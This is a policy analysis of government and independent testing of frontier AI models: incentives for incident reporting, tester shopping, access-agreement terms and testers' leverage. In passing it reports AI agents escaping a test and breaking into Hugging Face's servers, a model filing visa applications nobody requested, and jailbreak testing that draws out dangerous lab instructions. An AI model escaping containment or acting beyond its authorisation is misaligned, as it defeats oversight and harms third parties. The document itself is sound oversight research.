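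One compromise is to bar the regulator from using the report as evidence but still let it investigate the conduct. If knowing where to look raises the regulator's chance of proving the case to 50%, a company that reports faces an expected fine of 50, still more than the 30 it faces if it stays silent. The government can make the two equal by cutting the fine to 60 for a company that reports, since 0.5 × 60 = 30. Or it can raise the fine for a concealed accident to about 167, since 0.3 × 167 ≈ 50.

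| Rule | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100 | 30 |
| Regulator cannot use the report as evidence | 50 | 30 |
| The same, with a 40% discount for reporting | 30 | 30 |
| The same, with a higher fine for concealment | 50 | 50 |
| Full immunity for reported accidents | 0 | 30 |

Even a small advantage from reporting would persuade the company to report under either the discount or the higher fine. With the discount, the company still expects to pay 30 for an accident, the same as when it hid accidents, so it has as much reason to be careful as before, and the higher fine gives it more. Full immunity would probably produce the most reports, but legislators should avoid it because it leaves the company with no legal reason to be careful.

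All of these rules assume that somebody can impose a fine. A government needs a credible threat of liability before it can offer to reduce that liability in exchange for information, which is one way to reconcile the administration's embrace of liability in October with the leniency that Emergent described in November.

If protection depended on reporting within, say, three days of an incident, Anthropic would have missed the deadline every time. Its model filed one visa application in May and 19 in August, but the task force said that the company discovered the incidents only in late September. Counting from the date of discovery is fairer, though it rewards a company for not looking for incidents. The deadline could therefore also depend on when a competent company would have noticed. If a government offers leniency for a limited period, such as 12 months, reports made in that period should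 stay protected afterwards, or companies will stop reporting as the end approaches.

Legislators would probably want to exclude deliberate harm from any protection. That exclusion is simple to apply when a person causes the harm, but harder when an AI agent does. Nobody at Anthropic told the model to apply for visas, and almost any accident with an AI agent could look unintended the first time. The exclusion would be more useful if it also covered repeated harm, so that a company lost its protection if it knew about a weakness, did not fix it and let the same thing happen again.

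Publishing summaries could ease some of the worry about secrecy. A government could keep the full report confidential for 90 days, or until the company had fixed the problem, and then publish a summary of what happened, when the company learned of it and what the company changed. Companies can also publish some of this themselves, as Anthropic did for several incidents on 9 October, although Curi and colleagues noted that its account gave no details of the other government agencies involved.

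### How much of the harm is legal?

Legal protection would make it easier for a tester to publish bad results only if it reduced H, the harm that publication does to the developer. Most of the protections in the 2015 Act would not reduce H. Secrecy and privilege protect a developer from accidental disclosure, which is a risk whatever the tests show, so they lower the fixed cost, C. They do not protect the developer once the tester deliberately publishes a finding, because any plaintiff can then read it.

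With the earlier figures (B = 6, C = 2, H = 20 and R = 0), the developer accepted up to a 20% chance of an adverse publication. If secrecy and privilege halve C to 1, that limit rises only to 5/20, or 25%. To lower H, the law would also have to stop courts or regulators from using the published finding, or reduce the penalties for a company that had cooperated. If legal costs make up 8 of the 20 and the law removes them all, H falls to 12 and the limit rises to 5/12, or about 42%. That is just enough for the riskier developer described earlier, which expected a 40% chance of a serious finding, to keep participating.

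But this would be a lot to give up for access, because people injured by the model might lose their best evidence. Reducing regulators' fines would be easier to defend because victims could still sue, but it would lower H by less. If H fell only from 20 to 18, the ceiling would be 5/18, or about 28%, and the riskier developer would still refuse.

The rest of H is mostly bad publicity, which legal protection cannot remove. Bad publicity may matter more to developers as they start raising money on the stock market. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, the same month it had to explain the visa applications.

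## Do several government testers strengthen or weaken each other?

A developer that dislikes one government tester may be able to take its model to another. Tester shopping means choosing among testers, or among their results, to get the most favourable one. Extra testers catch more dangerous models if the public sees every result, but they can help a developer that shows outsiders only its best result.

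### Who could test the same model

By late 2026 a new American model could go to at least three government testers before release. AISI has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the commentary for CEPA. CAISSI has agreements with those four and xAI, and the NSA runs classified tests of hacking ability.

AISI and CAISSI also belong to a network of testing bodies that dates from 2024. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members under the network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes, but none is a separate member.

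| Tester | Role in testing |
|---|---|
| UK (AISI) | Tests models from four leading developers before release |
| US (CAISSI) | Has agreements for pre-release tests with the same four and xAI |
| US (NSA) | Runs classified tests under the June 2026 executive order |
| EU (AI Office) | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models; helped to run the network's hacking tests |
| Singapore | Has agreements on model testing with Anthropic and Microsoft |
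| South Korea | Tested three models jointly with Singapore in 2026 |
| Canada | Joins the network's tests; is exploring coordinated evaluations with the UK |
| Japan, Australia, France, Kenya | Join the network's tests |

Membership of the network does not guarantee early access to models. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reported Singapore's agreement with Microsoft in June, and Anthropic signed one with Singapore in October. But an Anthropic executive quoted in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) said that Singapore gets no priority access to the company's unreleased models.

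Governments also have different interests in the companies they test. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. A developer looking for a sympathetic government might start with one that has invested in it, though GIC's investment is not evidence that Singapore's testers are lenient.

### What the testers tell each other

The network's public work is mostly about methods. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its third round of joint tests, which covered AI agents. Nine members took part, but the United States did not. Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, while AISI led the tests of hacking. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), only three members ran the hacking tests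 themselves, including the EU's AI Office.

The report on the exercise calls the two models in the fraud and leakage tests "Model A" and "Model B", and explains that results were not its main focus. This is reasonable for work on methods, but a customer could not learn from it which product to avoid. In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to best practice, which covers choosing benchmarks, getting the best performance out of a model and making results comparable.

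Governments can share more sensitive findings in private. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries promise to exchange information on the capabilities and risks of frontier models, partly through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. One government's tester could use such channels to warn another's about a worrying model, although outsiders would not hear of the warning.

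### Three testers and one dangerous model

Suppose three testers each catch a dangerous model 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If all three must test every model and publish every failure, a dangerous model goes undetected only when all three miss it. The chance of that is 0.4³, or 6.4%, so together they catch 93.6% of dangerous models.

Now suppose the developer can hide any result it dislikes. A dangerous model gets no pass only if all three testers catch it, which has a probability of 0.6³, or 21.6%. So 78.4% of dangerous models get at least one pass, compared with 40% with a single tester, even though every tester is honest and as skilled as before.

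Both effects shrink when the testers use similar methods, because they tend to miss the same things. If the three testers always reach the same verdict on half of all models and judge the other half independently, the share they catch is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 93.6%, or 76.8%. The share of models with at least one pass, calculated by the same method, is 59.2%.

| Share of dangerous models | One tester | Three independent testers | Three testers with similar methods |
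|---|---|---|---|
| At least one failure, if every result is public | 60% | 93.6% | 76.8% |
| At least one pass, if the developer picks the result | 40% | 78.4% | 59.2% |

How much a pass should reassure outsiders therefore depends on whether they can see the other testers' results. The next table shows this for the three independent testers, again assuming that 10% of models are dangerous and that each tester wrongly fails 5% of safe ones.

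| What outsiders see | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| A pass from the only tester there is | 4.5% |
| One pass, with the other two results hidden | 8.0% |
| One pass and two failures | 87% |
| Three passes | 0.8% |

Without a test, the risk would be 10%, and a single pass that a developer has picked from three results barely lowers it. If the developer also had to disclose two failures, the same pass would barely reassure anyone.

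The drawback of publishing every failure is that three testers raise more false alarms than one. Of safe models, 14.3% would wrongly fail at least one of the three tests. Readers could worry only when at least two testers fail a model. That rule would wrongly flag 0.7% of safe models, but it would catch 64.8% of dangerous ones, only slightly better than a single tester. Publishing all the results lets readers decide which mistake would be worse.

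### How much honest testers disagree

Developers can shop for a lenient tester only if testers disagree, and a joint study by institutes in Singapore and South Korea shows how easily testers can disagree. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the two institutes tested the same three models on the same 12 office tasks. In one task, an agent had to send meeting notes to another company without revealing that its own side was thinking of suing. The institutes agreed on what counted as correct and safe, but each built its own software to run the tests.

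On the six tasks that Singapore designed, Model B did everything correctly and safely in 58.3% of Singapore's runs but 35.0% of South Korea's. Each figure comes from 60 runs, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer with both results could truthfully advertise the higher one.

The two institutes agreed much more closely on Model B's safety. It met every safety criterion in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of South Korea's, so the gap between their results came from how often it did the job correctly. They disagreed more about its safety on the six Korean tasks, where it met every criterion in 60.0% of Singapore's runs and 52.9% of South Korea's.

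The institutes used separate software, but their tests were also not fully independent, because both used the same AI model to play the user and to grade the results. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and found some gaps in how the grader had interpreted events. A mistake by the grader could appear in both sets of results, and their agreement would then make it look more credible.

When testers give scores instead of verdicts, a developer gains from picking the best score even if the testers are unbiased. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of three will be about 8.5 points too favourable on average. Harder tests usually have larger errors, so picking the best score may help the developer most on the abilities that testers understand least.

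### What happened when credit ratings became more competitive

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, and the company usually pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business. A third agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Politicians and regulators had hoped that more competition would improve ratings.

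Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found the opposite. They compared how S&P's and Moody's ratings changed in industries where Fitch grew at different rates. Where Fitch gained more of the market, the two agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched bond prices less closely and predicted default less well. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

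Shopping probably does not explain this. S&P and Moody's rated more than 99.95% of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated, so companies hardly ever used Fitch to avoid the other two. Becker and Milbourn suggest that the older agencies may have had less reason to protect their reputations once they expected those reputations to earn them less. If so, new testers can lower the standards of existing ones even when nobody can avoid being tested.

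But Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else about those industries could have both attracted Fitch and made ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn looked for several such causes. For example, companies' accounts predicted default as well where Fitch was strong as where it was weak, which suggests that the companies were not simply harder to judge. Their evidence is still weaker than that from the Gujarat experiment, where researchers assigned auditors randomly.

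Government AI testers also differ from rating agencies in that they do not depend on fees from the companies they examine. But they do compete for early access, which helps them recruit staff and impress ministers. This competition could weaken a strict tester, because a developer that already has a respectable pass from an easier tester gains less from a second one. In the participation condition, if the benefit of taking part, B, falls from 6 to 4 while C stays at 2, H at 20 and R at zero, the highest chance of an adverse publication that the developer will accept falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

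The other testers can also help the strict tester, because refusing it looks worse when all the others have had access. If this raises R, the harm from refusing, from zero to 2, the ceiling returns to 0.2. So more testers help only if refusing becomes embarrassing enough to outweigh the easier passes the others offer.

### Have AI developers shopped for testers?

The milder kind of shopping, choosing among results, has some precedent in AI. OpenAI promoted its own clean result for GPT-6 Astra over AISI's findings, but it did not conceal those findings, since it published both on the same day.

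It is harder to establish that developers choose among testers. One apparent example is Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI, but the most likely cause was the White House request that Stan described. If so, a government chose the tester, and nothing suggests that it chose American agencies for their leniency.

The two problems need different solutions. Publicity might shame a developer that avoids strict testers, but it would have little effect on a government that openly wants to go first.

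To prove that a developer had shopped for a lenient tester, an outsider would need to know which testers it approached, what they found and whether it then went elsewhere. Neither AISI nor CAISSI publishes a full list of its tests, and confidentiality agreements may cover the unpublished ones. A developer could therefore avoid a strict tester for years and seem only to have lacked time for another test.

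### Making it harder to choose

The easiest remedy is for testers to tell each other when they test a model and when a developer refuses them. If one tester learns that another has just failed a model, it can ask to see the same version. A public notice would help more, because customers could also ask about the missing results, and it would not have to reveal any dangerous details. Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing results into public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details. A list of tests and refusals could safely go in the public tier.

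In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister proposed a related trial in which countries would share lessons from serious AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). The same channels could carry notices of refusals, but governments would have to add these explicitly because a refusal is not an incident.

A second remedy is a minimum set of tests that every government tester runs. This would stop a developer from choosing a tester because it skips an awkward subject. Nguyen and colleagues want AI companies to pay for shared testing tools, so that results from different evaluators are comparable. But they want only funders outside the industry to pay for defining what "safe" means.

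Sharing tests makes testers more likely to miss the same dangers, and developers can train their models to pass the shared tests. The Canadian institute, which otherwise argues for as much openness as possible, would keep hazardous datasets and successful jailbreaks secret for similar reasons. Testers could share a short set of core tests and keep the rest of their work separate and private. The Korean and Singaporean results suggest that testers would also need to compare their software, since the same tasks and criteria produced different scores.

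Joint testing gives several teams access to the same version of a model, as the British and American institutes arranged in 2024. The developer then cannot give them conflicting accounts of what it supplied. The main danger is that the testers negotiate a single report and soften the wording until all of them accept it. They can avoid this by publishing their results side by side, as Singapore and South Korea did.

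Two teams can also estimate how many flaws they have both missed. Suppose the first finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, including six that the first also found. The second team found half of the flaws on the first team's list, so it probably finds about half of all flaws, and the total is about 20. Together they have found 16, which leaves roughly four. If the teams use similar methods, though, their lists will overlap more. With nine flaws in common, the same calculation gives a total of about 13. The teams have already found that many, so the estimate leaves none to find, even if both have missed a whole class of attack.

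Governments and developers could also promise not to make exclusive arrangements. A developer could still let one government test first, but it could not agree to keep others out. A fixed limit on the first tester's priority, such as ten days, would help. Without one, the first government to test a model could end up being the only one to test it before it goes on sale.

The broadest recent agreement would not prevent any of this. Nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. They agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which would make results easier to compare. But developers promised only to support independent evaluation where appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer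 that always chose the same friendly evaluator could reasonably claim to have kept this promise.

The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the declaration by the next day. Nichols (2026) points out in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that nobody had explained how the signatories would enforce it. The American absence matters most for AISI, given the White House request in September.

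Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported in September that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. If there were a single compulsory tester, developers could not shop around. But there would also be no second opinion, so if that tester became too close to the industry, there might be no rival to expose it.

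### The cost of more testers

Developers can reasonably object that several testers will ask them for much the same work. Each tester needs a secure connection, a version of the model without safeguards, and engineers' time to answer questions. In the CEPA commentary, Marta Granados Hernández warns that companies could face a "patchwork" of overlapping evaluations and confusing standards. Her concern is plausible, though her fellowship bears Google's name and Google would benefit from fewer tests.

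The burden could even lead developers to stop cooperating. If three testers each impose a fixed cost of 2, C rises to 6. If the extra tests bring the developer no extra benefit, B stays at 6, and with R at zero the ceiling on adverse publication falls to (6 − 6)/20, or zero. The developer will then cooperate only if the testers never publish anything it dislikes. If the testers share one secure set-up and one testing period, and this cuts the total cost to 3, the ceiling rises to 0.15.

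More testers also mean more places from which a model or its secrets could leak. If each tester has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one is about 3% with three testers and nearly 10% with ten. Testers can also lose control of the agents they are testing, as happened in AISI's accident in July 2026. These risks are good reasons not to send every unreleased model to every member of the network, but weaker reasons to withhold a model from a second tester that can work on the developer's own servers and never holds a copy.

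Testers could reduce the burden and the risk by dividing up the work. One might specialise in biology and another in hacking. Kenya's institute, which wrote its own fraud tasks for the network's joint exercise, could concentrate on languages and scams that larger institutes overlook. But if only one tester covers each danger, nobody can check its results, and a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny of its model's hacking skills only has to put off one institute. For the most serious dangers, a second team should repeat at least some of the first team's tests.

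## Which terms in a voluntary agreement protect a tester's independence?

The most useful terms let a tester publish its findings, and report any refusal of access, without the developer's consent. The tester can still use these rights if the relationship breaks down, but a promise of access helps little once the developer no longer wants to keep it. Few agreements are public, and some of the published terms give the developer a say over what the tester may publish.

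### What is public about the agreements

DSIT's public *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models and more exchange of technical information, for 36 months. It does not define "priority" or set a number of days, and it contains nothing about publishing findings or withdrawing access. It is explicitly not legally binding. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research memorandum between AISI and the company that covers shared data and joint publications.

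Most of the main memorandum covers other work by Google DeepMind, which will explore a version of its Gemini model for government departments, develop another based on England's national curriculum, and give British scientists priority access to its research tools. A harsh AISI finding about its models would therefore embarrass a partner of AISI's own ministry. The memorandum rules out any advantage for Google in bidding for public contracts, but it has no similar protection for AISI's findings.

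The texts of the American agreements do not appear to be public. NIST has described them in general terms and says they are flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. This flexibility could help testers respond to a new danger, but outsiders cannot tell whether it also lets a developer shorten a test.

More is known about private evaluators' contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from several. Evaluators had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and the excerpts do not limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR and Apollo Research have both published reports after such a review. The contract terms were also confidential, so evaluators could not freely tell readers what they had agreed to.

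Under the terms in the excerpts, the results of testing a "non-public model" are confidential, and the definition includes any version that OpenAI has not released by the date of publication. Taken literally, that covers a version with its safeguards removed, which the public normally never gets. Evaluators would then have the least freedom to publish the tests that reveal most about a model's abilities. Under another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but the model would probably be obsolete by then.

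OpenAI's newer terms protect independence better. In November 2026 it agreed to let staff from four organisations work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of AI models). Transluce set out its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

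| | Google DeepMind memorandum | OpenAI's 2025 contracts | Transluce pilot | Apollo pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of access | 36 months overall; time with each model not stated | Not in the excerpts | Six weeks | Four months |
| Developer's control over publication | Not stated | Written approval | May request redaction of any non-public information; no results on internal-only models | May request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
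| Can the tester explain its terms? | The text is public | No, the terms are confidential | Yes | Yes |

### Access and the choice of tests

If an agreement promises access but sets no minimum length, a developer can hand over a model four days before launch and still comply. The minimum should be set in working days and should start only when the tester has a version that works. The British and American institutes lost time with o1 in 2024 because the early version had trouble using tools. The agreement also needs to specify the kind of access, or a developer could supply a model with its safeguards still on.

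A tester that can choose its own tests can investigate subjects the developer would rather avoid. But developers often limit what the tester can choose from. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only for one training run. That run is OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, so the restriction does not look like an attempt to steer METR towards a harmless run. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

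In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it prefers to test the developer's own safety claims. At OpenAI, for example, it will examine the claim that models have not tried to subvert their developers' control during internal use. A specific claim makes it harder for the tester to soften a bad result, because readers can ask whether the claim held up. But a developer can avoid an awkward test by making no claim about the subject, so the tester should be free to add its own questions.

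These pilots offer less than the companies promised in September, when they spoke of "employee-like" access. Transluce says its access is not comparable. Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them.

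### Comments, redactions and deadlines

A developer should see a draft before publication so that it can correct mistakes in the draft and fix flaws before attackers learn of them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asks for time to fix the problems testers find before they are published. This is reasonable if the time is limited. Without a deadline, a developer could keep asking for another round of comments and delay a report indefinitely without having to admit that it had blocked it.

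An agreement also needs to define narrowly what the company can ask to redact. Almost everything an embedded tester learns is non-public, so Transluce's terms would let OpenAI ask to remove most of the evidence from a report. Apollo's terms limit the reasons for redactions more strictly, but OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affected its findings, but readers would still have to take the conclusion partly on trust.

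A better rule would limit redaction to trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends publishing enough for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits. A tester could meet that standard while withholding the prompts that broke a model's safeguards, as long as it reported how often they worked.

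Someone other than the developer also has to settle disputes about what counts as a secret. Transluce will give its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can compare it with the public version. This check is useful, but the committee oversees OpenAI and is not a neutral outsider. AISI and the developer could agree on a reviewer before testing begins.

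### Refusals, withdrawals and the next model

A tester that has signed no confidentiality agreement can tell the public that a developer refused it a model. A disclosure clause is meant to preserve that freedom when a tester signs an agreement. Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Apollo may have already used a similar right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly leaving Apollo unable to reach a conclusion about the models or their safeguards.

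Requiring a company to give notice before it withdraws access reduces the pressure on a tester to protect its access to future models. In the earlier example, a harsh report carried a 20% risk of losing access to ten future models, an average loss of two tests. If the company releases four models a year and must give 12 months' notice, the tester keeps access to four of the ten whatever it publishes, and its average loss falls to 1.2 tests (20% of six).

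The tester can also separate the staff who negotiate access from those who write the findings, without needing any developer's agreement. An official who will soon have to ask a developer for its next model should not be editing the report on its last one. Separating the roles is harder for a small body such as the American centre, where the same few experts may have to do both jobs. It could at least record any changes to the findings that its negotiators request.

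The developer may also want a say over the tester's staff. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the people it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are fair reasons, but a developer could use them to exclude a critic. This would be harder if the agreement required written reasons for rejections and let the tester publish the number of people rejected.

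### A serious flaw a week before launch

A short clause could combine most of these protections:

> The developer will supply each new frontier model at least 20 working days before release, both as the public will receive it and with its safeguards removed. The tester will choose its tests and report any serious flaw to the developer within one day. The developer may comment on the draft report for ten working days but may not veto a finding. The tester will remove from the report only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. The tester may state on the day of release how many serious flaws remain unfixed, and will publish its report within 30 days. It may disclose at any time that the developer has refused, shortened or withdrawn access. Either party may end this agreement with 12 months' notice, and the tester's rights to publish will continue afterwards.

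Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on a Monday. The Monday before, the tester finds a jailbreak that makes the public version give dangerous laboratory instructions in 30 of 50 attempts. The tester tells the developer by Tuesday.

If the developer sends a repaired version on Friday, the tester can spend the weekend repeating the attack and trying new ones. Suppose the attack now works in two of 50 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so the tester might still count the flaw as unfixed. The tester would report both results and the dates, but not the jailbreak itself.

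The developer could instead launch without repairing the flaw, and the tester could not stop it. But the tester could announce on launch day that one serious flaw remained, without describing it. This might encourage attackers to look for the flaw, though they would probably attack a new model anyway. Customers could ask the developer about the flaw and wait for an answer before using the model.

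If the developer responded by cutting off access, it would break the agreement. The tester could announce the breach that day and publish what it had already found, so cutting off access would draw attention to the flaw rather than hide it.

Under the terms in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, the tester would have needed written approval even for the launch-day statement, and a developer busy with its launch could have held the statement up by not replying. If the released model differed from the tested one, the result might also have stayed confidential because it was the output of a non-public version.

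Under this clause, the two sides could still disagree about what "serious" means. They should define it before testing starts, because a week before launch they would have no time and little desire to agree on a definition.

### Protecting staff who talk to testers

Testers also depend on the developer's employees, who know where the problems are and may fear for their jobs if they discuss them. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In a letter to OpenAI dated 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited new reporting and research suggesting that the company might have limited the independent audit.

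A month later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not give details.

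Korbak said that OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on making sure AI models can be monitored. According to the researchers' letter, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

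The public evidence does not show who was right. Korbak could have broken a rule about what he could share even while doing his job, and OpenAI could have enforced a real rule more harshly because it disliked the result. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees from talking to testers, as the three researchers feared.

An agreement could reduce this risk by listing what employees may discuss with a tester and through which channels. The developer would promise not to punish anyone who followed the list in good faith, and an independent person would hear disputes. The developer could still dismiss someone who leaked a model's weights. With a written list, both sides could at least have argued about whether Korbak had followed it.

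Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Formal confirmation makes the company, rather than one employee, responsible for a statement, which may protect the employee. But the requirement also lets OpenAI keep an accurate account out of the report if Apollo cannot find other evidence for it.

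### Standards written by evaluators

Private evaluators have tried to set common standards through the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs. In December 2025, the forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its conditions at OpenAI.

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) when it came out in September. Under these conditions, evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose the terms of their work. The companies they examine should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. The British government would struggle to meet the condition on other business because its memorandum with Google DeepMind covers much more than testing.

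Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has serious gaps. For example, its employment check misses recent jobs at AI companies and pending job offers, and its donors can have undisclosed stakes in those companies. Bak-Coleman calls the resulting evaluations "clearly captured". That goes too far, because a gap in a policy makes influence possible but doesn't prove that it changed a result.

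Bak-Coleman's criticism about future access is harder to answer. An evaluator may meet every rule on money and employment and still hold back unfavorable findings because it hopes to be invited again. No checklist for evaluators can remove that incentive, since the developer decides whom to invite. The developer would have to commit in advance to giving the evaluator access to several releases.

### Will developers sign, and keep their word?

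Google DeepMind's memorandum is not legally binding, so AISI could not enforce it in court. Even a binding contract might not help much. A lawsuit could take longer than the model stays on sale, and a judge would struggle to calculate damages for a missed test. A government that wanted the company to invest in its country might not sue at all.

The right to publish is more durable because the tester needs nothing further from the developer to use it. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September 2026, a notice period would not have removed the White House's objection. But with a clear right to disclose refusals, AISI could have told the public about the refusal on launch day, and outsiders would not have had to rely on press reports.

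Developers know this too, so strict terms may deter them from signing. With the earlier figures (B = 6, C = 2, H = 20 and R = 0), a developer accepts up to a 20% chance of an adverse publication. If the new terms would raise that chance to 30%, the developer will refuse to sign, and the tester will not get access to the model.

Giving every developer the same terms weakens this objection, because part of the harm from a bad report comes from looking worse than rivals whose flaws remain private. Suppose this part is 12 of the 20 units, and falls to 4 when rivals publish under the same rules. H is then 8 + 4 = 12, so the developer accepts up to a 4/12, or 33%, chance of an adverse publication and now has reason to sign.

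This works best for developers whose models have ordinary flaws. A developer whose model is much worse than the others may suffer more from a fair comparison, so it would still have reason to refuse.

Using the same agreement for every company also helps officials resist requests for special treatment. If AISI negotiates separately and gives one company a veto, the next will ask for one too. With a common agreement, AISI can reply that a concession to one company would mean changing the terms for all of them.

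A voluntary agreement risks letting the most reluctant company set the terms. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 attracted nine companies, perhaps partly because it asked them to do so little beyond their existing practices. A tester could avoid this by letting willing developers sign first instead of waiting for all of them to agree. It could publish the standard text, a list of signatories and any changes they had obtained, so that a company that wanted a veto would have to ask for it in public.

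## What leverage does a tester have before it can compel access?

A developer can refuse to sign even a fair agreement, so a tester without legal powers needs refusal to have bad consequences for the developer. R measures those consequences in the participation condition. With the earlier figures (B = 6, C = 2 and H = 20), each extra 2 units of R add ten percentage points to the highest chance of an adverse publication that a developer will accept. The tester controls very little of R, most of which is in the hands of governments, journalists and customers, who may want something quite different from honest tests.

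### Government purchasing

A government could refuse to buy any model that its testers had not examined. If a developer's public contracts were worth 3 units, this rule would raise R from zero to 3 and the ceiling on adverse publication from 0.2 to 0.35. The rule would have to specify the tester, or a developer could qualify with a pass from the most lenient one it could find.

The US government attaches other conditions to the AI it buys. MeriTalk reports that the Office of Management and Budget gave federal agencies until early March 2026 to make sure their AI was "truthful" and did not favour certain "ideological dogmas". The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, has considered privacy and security standards for AI contractors, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. In July, Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) announced a bill to stop agencies from buying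 systems that can generate sexual images of children, or intimate images of people without their consent. NIST would lead the testing. Of these measures, the bill comes closest to making tests a condition of sale, though it covers only one kind of abuse.

An agency that relies on a model may find it hard to stop buying it, which makes a threat to do so less credible. But *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that President Trump has ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war, and Anthropic sued.

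So the government is willing to give up a leading supplier, but it gave up Anthropic over a dispute unrelated to refusing a test. Anthropic could not have kept the contracts by giving testers more access. A penalty adds to R only if cooperating avoids it. If a developer loses its contracts either way, the loss appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out.

### Publicity, customers and insurers

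Publicly naming a developer that refuses access is much easier than boycotting it. Politico did this in spring 2024, and two of the three companies it named, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave AISI early access later that year. The publicity may have helped, although the companies might just have needed time to arrange access. The British government has been more secretive about which companies refused, even when MPs asked for the names.

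Naming a company can also be unfair if the tester does not know why the company refused. If AISI had named Anthropic for withholding Mythos 5.1, readers would probably have blamed the company for a decision that came from the White House. A tester that publishes a refusal should therefore include the developer's reason, or state that the developer gave none.

Customers could require independent tests in their contracts. A single bank has little influence over a frontier developer, but a hundred banks with the same clause would be harder to ignore. For the most capable models, however, customers compete for access. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership of the programme that gives companies early access to new models as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A company that badly wants a model is unlikely to reject it because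 it hasn't been independently tested.

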